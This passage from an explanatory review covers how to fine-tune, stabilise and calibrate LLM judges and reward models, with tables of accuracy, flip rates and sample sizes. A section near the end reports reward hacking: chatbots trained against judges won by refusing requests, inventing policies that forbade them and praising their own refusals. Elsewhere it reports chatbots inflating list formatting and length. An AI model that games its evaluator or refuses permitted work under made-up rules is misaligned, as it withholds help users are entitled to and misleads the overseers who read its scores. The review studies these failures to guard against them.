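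It is less clear that fine-tuning was needed. The labels reached the proprietary models only through an optimised prompt with examples, which lowered their scores to nearly zero. Nobody tried correcting their output, and alpha can be very low just because a judge misuses the scale. In the study by Janusko and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had an alpha of −0.539 on toxicity with a short rubric. Reversing its scale raised this to 0.391. Giving the model the annotators' full guidelines raised it to 0.644 without any training. The guidelines helped all four models on toxicity but had mixed effects on bias and personalisation.

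### Thousands of labels

*Human-Residual Steering* found that LoRA did best with full training sets, which ranged from 216 to about 18,000 items. The researchers measured the distance between the judge's grade probabilities and the spread of human ratings. This distance is 0 when the two match exactly and about 0.83 when they don't overlap at all. Averaged over 14 tasks and three seeds, it was 0.565 for the unfitted judge, 0.377 for the best output correction, 0.352 for steering and 0.338 for LoRA.

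LoRA beat steering on 13 of the 14 tasks, including all four that had just 216 training items, though each of those four had only 72 test items. Steering trained about 88 times fewer parameters than LoRA, but on the largest rating task it still took about 189 minutes from start to finish, compared with 210 to 240 for LoRA.

Full fine-tuning did worst of the methods here. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained all the weights of Mistral-Small-24B on 3,349 human labels and fitted a 41-number probe to the same labels. The untrained judge scored 51% on LLMBar, which we can calculate from the other figures.

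| Test pairs | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 (225) | 78.7% | 81.8% | 89.3% |
| LLMBar (47) | 51% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| JudgeBench (93) | 54.8% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (225) | 71.6% | 56.9% | 70.7% |
| All (590) | 70.0% | 65.9% | 75.3% |

The overall drop comes from the safety pairs, where the fine-tuned judge got 33 fewer right than before, while it got nine more right on the other 365 pairs. Safety pairs made up a large part of the pool, so a lack of relevant examples probably doesn't explain the drop. LoRA had raised accuracy on the same benchmark by almost nine points with a thirteenth as many labels, though with different judges.

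Mukherjee and Sitaram used the training software's default settings and did not search for better ones. They say that a tuned recipe might avoid the drop, and they do not claim that probes beat well-tuned fine-tuning in general. The table also shows only one training run, and the BERT experiments showed that a bad learning rate or an unlucky seed can ruin a run that would otherwise have worked. Still, the result shows that a standard recipe with thousands of labels can make a judge worse at something it could already do. The probe carried less risk, since deleting 41 numbers restores the original judge.

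### Choosing by budget and task

With up to about 100 rated items, output correction is a sensible default because it is the simplest method to fit and nothing clearly beats it. It suits judges that rank answers well but misuse the scale or overstate their confidence. For pairwise comparisons, the first step should be averaging over both answer orders. This needs no labels and raised average accuracy on the eight benchmarks above from 57.7% to 62.5%, although it lowered accuracy on LLMBar.

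With a few hundred pairwise labels, a probe is worth trying if the length score is high and length will still predict quality where the team plans to use the judge. Attribute reweighting looks better when the labels come from several sources with different standards and the team can afford the extra calls. LoRA could beat both by a wide margin or make the judge worse. The team can't tell which from the published results, so it has to hold back some of its labels to find out.

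At around 1,000 labelled items from one task, LoRA probably becomes the better choice for accuracy on that task. The evidence doesn't favour full fine-tuning at any of these label counts, but it comes from a single run.

### Accuracy and variance are different questions

These comparisons all rank methods by average accuracy or average error, which can hide a high flip rate. Two LoRA judges with the 88.1% accuracy reported for LLMBar could disagree on up to 23.8% of pairs. Two probes fitted to the same labels and readings would never disagree, even though they are less accurate.

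The probe is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, so it has the single best solution described earlier. Attribute reweighting and simple output correction are stable for much the same reason. Their results still depend on which labels the team collected, but fitting so few numbers limits this dependence too, according to the variance formula for linear judges.

Steering and learned prompts don't have this guarantee, even though they leave the weights alone. Their training signal passes through many layers of the frozen network, so different starting values can lead to different solutions. Janusko and colleagues trained their prompts with three seeds. The standard deviation of alpha was at most 0.015 for Qwen 3.5 9B but as high as 0.09 for Llama 3.2 1B, where one setting was highly unstable. They used 9,615 training items, so a few hundred labels might well give a larger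 spread. They did not test LoRA on the same data.

In a small comparison of frozen and fine-tuned judges, *Human-Residual Steering* reports the spread over three seeds for each method, but on 12 of its 14 tasks the seed also changed which items were in the training and test sets. On those tasks, the standard deviation averaged 0.012 for steering and 0.013 for LoRA, and much of it may come from the changing test items. The split stayed fixed on Scruples, where people judge who was in the wrong in a personal story. The standard deviation there was 0.000 for output correction, 0.002 for steering and 0.008 for LoRA. This is the order theory would predict, but it rests on three runs of one task with 8,000 training items.

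The other studies repeated only part of their comparisons. Mukherjee and Sitaram reran their probes with a second seed, and the averages on LLMBar moved by at most 1.2 points. But averaging over 50 judges hides most of the change in any one judge, and Mukherjee and Sitaram report no second seed for LoRA or full fine-tuning. *JudgeProfile* redrew the training labels ten times to test how many labels reweighting needs, but did not include LoRA in that experiment.

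Wang and Lee ran each fine-tuned judge once because its output is deterministic. Running the same judge again would give the same output, but training it again with a different seed could have produced a different judge.

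## How can a fine-tuned judge be made more stable, and how can one check?

There are several ways to make a fine-tuned judge more repeatable. Researchers have mostly tested them for accuracy and have hardly measured how much they lower the flip rate, so a team that needs to know has to measure the flip rate of its own judge.

### Small steps, and enough of them

The easiest remedy is to use a low learning rate and train for enough steps. This prevents failed runs like those seen with BERT, where the early steps were too large and training stopped too soon. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, trained reward models with LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00001, in batches of 16, for two passes over the data. The loss on held-out comparisons levelled off during the second pass and did not improve in a third. For full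 fine-tuning, which overfits more easily, they used a fifth of that learning rate and a single pass.

A team with few labels should copy the number of training steps rather than the number of passes over the data. Two passes over 8,000 pairs, the smallest set that Yang and colleagues used, take 1,000 steps. Two passes over 500 pairs take only about 62 steps, and reaching 1,000 would take 32 passes. That many passes can make a judge memorise its labels and become overconfident, so the team has to monitor the loss on held-out pairs. Changing the learning rate cannot settle verdicts that the labels don't determine.

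### Protecting the original features

In a reward model, the team can fit the new output layer before training anything else, which reduces the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described. Fitting the layer with penalised logistic regression should also remove one source of randomness, because every run would start from the same output layer, though the order of the data would still vary.

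*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) starts its reward models this way. It adopted the step from earlier work, so the best direct evidence for the step still comes from image classification.

Another option is to penalise training for damaging the original model. Yang and colleagues keep the language model's word-predicting output layer next to the new scoring layer and train both together. The loss is

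(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss,

where the text loss is low when the model gives the preferred answers a high probability. Both layers read the same internal state, so discarding features needed for writing raises the text loss. The default α is only 0.01. In their tests, out-of-distribution accuracy was lower with α at 0 or 0.1 than with values in between.

The table gives their accuracy figures for reward models built on Gemma-2B. The first test set comes from the same source as the training data, and the other two differ from that data. One of these two, HHH-Alignment, covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

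| Training pairs | Method | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen network, new output layer | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | With text loss | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen network, new output layer | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Average of three fine-tuned models | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
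| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Average of three fine-tuned models | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

With 8,000 pairs, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than the frozen network on HHH-Alignment, as the distortion argument predicts, but not on MT-Bench. Training with the text loss did better than ordinary fine-tuning in every comparison. It also beat the average of three models, except on MT-Bench with 400,000 pairs, and required training only one model.

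Repeatability is hard to judge from these results because the table gives one figure per setting and no spread across seeds. Even 8,000 pairs is far more than most teams can label. The penalty may also preserve biases that a team wants to remove, as a similar penalty may have done in some of the reward models Christian and colleagues tested.

Later work tries other ways to make reward models less fragile. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) attributes overconfident scores on unfamiliar answers to large variations in the models' internal states. Chatbots trained with its more robust 8-billion-parameter reward models wrote answers 40% shorter and raised their win rate by 7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic chatbot benchmark. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on a large amount of unlabelled data before training it on human labels.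 For a judge that writes its verdict, Li and Wagle's penalty for moving a model's other predictions away from those of the original model serves a similar purpose.

### How much averaging can help

A team can also train several judges and average their scores. Suppose each judge's score has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The average of k judges then has an error with variance

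ρs² + (1 − ρ)s² / k.

The first term is the error that the judges share, and adding more judges does not reduce it. With ρ = 0.6 and five judges, the variance is 0.6s² + 0.08s² = 0.68s², so the typical error falls by only about 18%. With an unlimited number of judges, it would fall by 23%.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for reward models that share a pretraining run. If flip rates are proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, the flip rates from the T5 experiment imply correlations between 0.45 and 0.74.

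Averaging improves repeatability more than accuracy, because it doesn't remove the errors that all the judges share. If a team keeps the same base model and labels, those errors are the same every time. Two separately trained groups of five judges then differ only because of the errors that vary between training runs, so their flip rate should be lower than that of single judges by a factor of about √5, or 2.2.

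Eisenstein and colleagues compared groups of five T5 reward models that differed only in the fine-tuning seed with groups of five that had different pre-trainings. Each group picked the best of many sampled summaries, and a larger reward model compared the picks with ordinary summaries. Picks by single reward models with 3 billion weights won 85.3% of these comparisons on average. The figure was 87.3% for groups that differed only in the seed and 90% for groups with different pre-trainings. A separate language model, not trained on the preference data, also preferred the summaries picked by groups with different pre-trainings. On the Helpfulness task, its judgments showed no significant difference between the two kinds of group, but both beat single models.

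Neither kind of group removed the errors that all its members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot against a group whose members had different pre-training, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the source. Each member made the same mistake, so the group's scores showed no uncertainty.

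Combining judges from different developers may not help much either. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents that operate computers, found that the top judges tend to fail on the same hard items. A majority vote of the best three beat the best single judge by about one point but cost several times as much.

Averaging repeated calls to one judge reduces the variation between reruns, but it doesn't remove errors that came from the judge's training seed or labels, because every call goes to the same trained model. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) reports that averaging eight calls instead of using one cut the share of ties from 20.4% to 4.5%.

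### Averaging weights

Running five judges takes five times as much compute as running one. Ramé and colleagues avoid this by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into a single model. The reward models all derive from the same pre-trained model, but their fine-tuning runs differ in data order, learning rate and dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training). Some runs also start from different checkpoints saved during instruction training.

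Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually ruins them, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. It can work here because fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way from a common start. Over short distances the network is nearly linear, so for two runs with weights φ₁ and φ₂,

r((φ₁ + φ₂) / 2) ≈ ½ r(φ₁) + ½ r(φ₂).

On unfamiliar summaries, averaging weights and averaging scores gave almost the same accuracy, and both beat single runs by less than a point.

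The two methods differed more when the researchers reversed 25% of the training labels. The weight average reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the score average did, and was slightly more accurate on new summaries. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer model, in which each run either learns a feature or misses it. If a share p of the runs learn a feature, averaging their scores multiplies its effect by p. Averaging their weights multiplies its effect by p in each layer, or p² overall. A feature that 90% of runs learn therefore keeps 81% of its effect under weight averaging, while one that 20% of runs learn keeps 4% instead of 20%. Weight averaging thus suppresses the features that vary most between seeds, including those that help a run memorise wrong labels.

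The largest reported gain came from training summarising models against the reward models. A summarising model trained against an average of six runs beat one trained against the best single run in 79.4% of comparisons. A language model judged these comparisons using the same labelling method that had produced the training data, so the result doesn't show what people would prefer. Averaging ten runs instead of six delayed the collapse in quality but did not raise peak quality.

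Weight averaging only works on runs that start from the same pre-trained model, which rules out the more diverse groups of models that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues. It also keeps any biases the runs share. For example, Ramé and colleagues say that if the reward models all rely on length, their average probably will too. And because averaging leaves a single model, a team can't use disagreement between models to flag uncertain items.

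*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) supports the role of correlation in its analysis of merging a small judge trained on single answers with one trained on pairs. The merged judge behaves like a group of two, and the reduction in variance vanishes as the correlation between their errors approaches 1. Training the judges on separate data lowers the correlation, but dividing a fixed set of labels adds no information. For a linear judge, halving the labels doubles each judge's variance, and averaging the two only reduces it to that of a single judge trained on all the labels.

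Plain averaging of the weights from several fine-tuning runs may be the wrong choice if the runs have moved far apart. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), methods that preserve the size and spread of the weights do better than plain averaging when the models' weights point in very different directions. The advantage shrinks when the models are close enough for plain averaging to work.

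### What happens to a model trained against the judge

A judge's errors matter more when its scores are used to train another model. Random variation between runs of the judge partly averages out over a long training run. An error from the judge's own training stays fixed, so the other model can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates, which researchers call reward hacking.

Yang and colleagues trained single reward models on 20,000 pairs, used each one to train a Gemma chatbot, and tracked the chatbot's quality with the separate reward model that had labelled the pairs. When the reward model was trained without the text loss, quality began falling early in the chatbot's training while the training reward kept rising, but with the text loss both rose together. GPT-4o then compared the chatbots from the two kinds of reward model on 100 prompts. With reward models built on Gemma, it chose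 the text-loss chatbot on 68 prompts and the other on 27. With reward models built on Mistral, the counts were 73 and 21.

The damage also depends on how close the competing answers are in quality. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that judge noise affects this training when it is large compared with the true differences within a group. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for true quality and 0.4 for the judge's error, the error makes up 80% of the variance in the scores. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales these differences, which are mostly error, to the same size as those in any other group.

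To limit the risk, Banerjee and colleagues penalised the trained model more for moving away from its starting behaviour on answers where their ten reward-model heads disagreed. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 80 times with this penalty and 80 times with an ordinary one. A larger reward model rated 29% of the ordinary runs below the starting model, compared with 5% of the runs with the new penalty. Average quality was about the same with both penalties.

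Both sets of runs used the average score of the ten heads, so the 29% does not measure the risk of using one unstable reward model. The differences between runs came from training GPT-2 repeatedly, not from retraining the judge. As written in the paper, the new penalty is the ordinary one multiplied by the variance of the scores. Those variances were mostly well above 1, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty alone.

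### A judge can agree well and still train badly

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's accuracy predicts how well it trains other models. The researchers had a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, grade answers from 0 to 9, and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of its grades. Some judges gave a grade immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained chatbots against each judge and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

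The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and what happened to the chatbots.

| Fine-tuned judge | Agreement | Grades from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fell as training went on |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 0.897 | Fell as training went on |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | Fell as training went on |
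| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b, then reinforcement learning | 0.859 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b, then reinforcement learning | 0.893 | Rose to a high level |

The judge with the highest agreement on a fixed test set led to reward hacking when another model was optimised against it, while the judge with the lowest agreement did not. Test-set agreement therefore did not predict reward hacking.

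The successful chatbots that Liu and colleagues inspected won by refusing the request, inventing a policy that forbade it, and adding a note praising the refusal. One Llama-3.1-8B chatbot used this strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs they examined. It beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge.

Averaging judges trained with different seeds would probably not have prevented this, because the same trick worked on a small Qwen judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. A team that trains a model against its judge therefore needs people to read the outputs during training, even if the judge's verdicts are highly repeatable.

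### A design for checking stability

No published study appears to have used the full check described here, but a team can do it with ordinary training runs. Suppose the team has 700 human-labelled pairs. It keeps 200 for testing and draws five training sets from the other 500, each with 500 pairs drawn with replacement. Some pairs then appear more than once in a set and others not at all, which imitates collecting the labels again. The team trains five judges with different seeds on each set, then runs all 25 judges twice on the 200 test pairs.

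Each redrawn set contains only about 316 different pairs, so the check probably overstates the instability somewhat. It also doesn't measure how the judge would change with new annotators. If several people labelled each pair, the team can redraw the annotators as well.

The 25 judges provide three flip rates. The rates in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Comparison | Number of comparisons | Flip rate | Increase |
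|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, run twice | 25 | 2% | 2 points from rerun noise |
| Same training set, different seeds | 50 | 11% | 9 points from the seed |
| Different training sets and seeds | 250 | 17% | 6 points from the labels |

Subtracting one row from the next works because the chance that two independent verdicts differ, 2p(1 − p), is twice the variance of a single verdict. Each row adds one source of variation to the row above, and the variances from these sources sum to the total.

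Averaging five seeds would reduce the flip rate from 17% to about 14%, which is less than the 9 points. Averaging acts on scores, whose variance is roughly proportional to the square of the flip rate. The flip rates in the last two rows are 11% and 17%, and their squares are 121 and 289, so seed and rerun noise contribute 121 parts of the variance and the labels contribute the other 168. Averaging five seeds leaves 121/5 + 168, or about 192, and the square root of that is about 14. Reducing the flip rate much further would take more labels.

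The team should repeat the measurement on items unlike the training data, such as answers from newer models or in a different format. Measuring flip rates doesn't require human labels, so this second set can be large.

The team should also run the original model, without fine-tuning, on everything. This shows whether a high rerun rate existed before training. It also reveals damage shared by all the runs on the 200 labelled test pairs. The team counts losses (pairs the original model got right and at least 20 of the 25 judges got wrong) and gains (pairs the original model got wrong and at least 20 judges got right). Some losses are normal, because the original model will have guessed a few hard pairs correctly. If losses outnumber gains on some kind of item, training has probably damaged the judge there, however stable its verdicts are. For a reward model, the control can be the original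 model's prompted verdict or a frozen copy with only the output layer fitted.

### How many items, and how much computing

For two judges compared on n items, a flip rate f has a standard error of √(f(1 − f)/n). A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives these approximate numbers of items.

| True flip rate | For ±3 points | For ±2 points | For ±1 point |
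|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 460 | 1,800 |
| 10% | 380 | 860 | 3,500 |
| 20% | 680 | 1,500 | 6,100 |

With 100 items and a true rate of 10%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±6 points, which is too wide to distinguish a fairly stable judge from an unstable one.

Using all 25 judges reduces the number of test items needed, because each item then has its own flip rate instead of a single yes or no. Suppose a quarter of the items are contested, each with a flip rate of 40%, and the rest never change. The average flip rate is 10%, and the variance between items is 0.25 × 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.03, a third of the 0.09 for a single pair of judges. About 290 items are then enough for ±2 points. This interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test items. To check how much the results depend on the particular training sets, the team can leave out one of the five at a time and recalculate.

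Repeated training runs need only modest compute when labels are few. Yang and colleagues needed about 30 GPU hours to train a 2-billion-parameter reward model for two passes over 40,000 pairs, and 94 for a 7-billion-parameter one. At the same rate, 25 two-pass runs on 500 pairs would take about 10 GPU hours for the smaller model and 29 for the larger. With 20 passes per run, they would take ten times as long.

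### Correcting scores after retraining

Teams often use a judge to estimate what share of a model's answers are correct. An imperfect judge gives a biased estimate, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct. The correction needs the judge's sensitivity q₁, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity q₀, the share of incorrect answers it rejects. If the true share of correct answers is θ, the judge on average accepts a share

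p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Both rates are specific to one trained judge. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and half of the answers are correct. It accepts 60% of them, and the formula correctly gives (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = 50%. After retraining, the judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.8. Its accuracy on these answers is still 80%, but it now accepts 50% of them. With the old rates, the formula gives (0.5 − 0.3)/0.6 = 33%, so the evaluated model would seem 17 points worse even though its answers had not changed.

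The two judges could produce this error with a flip rate of only 10%, but only if every changed verdict went from "correct" to "incorrect". A new fine-tuning seed alone caused that flip rate among the T5 reward models. If changes in the two directions balanced, the rates would hardly move. The team can't know which has happened without measuring both rates again.

The team can measure these rates again without new human labels by running each retrained judge on the same human-labelled calibration answers, as long as none of them were in its training data. With only 100 correct and 100 incorrect calibration answers and the first judge's rates, the 95% interval for a true share of 50% is about ±9 points, even if the judge has graded an unlimited number of other answers. Narrowing it to ±5 points takes about 320 of each. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, then collecting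 more of whichever kind adds more to the uncertainty. For the first judge, that would be incorrect answers, since it makes more mistakes on them.

The corrected estimate stays unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration set and the new answers, provided the judge's two rates stay the same. A fine-tuned judge's rates may change on unfamiliar answers, so the calibration set should resemble the answers the judge will grade. The correction applies only to the average, not to individual verdicts.
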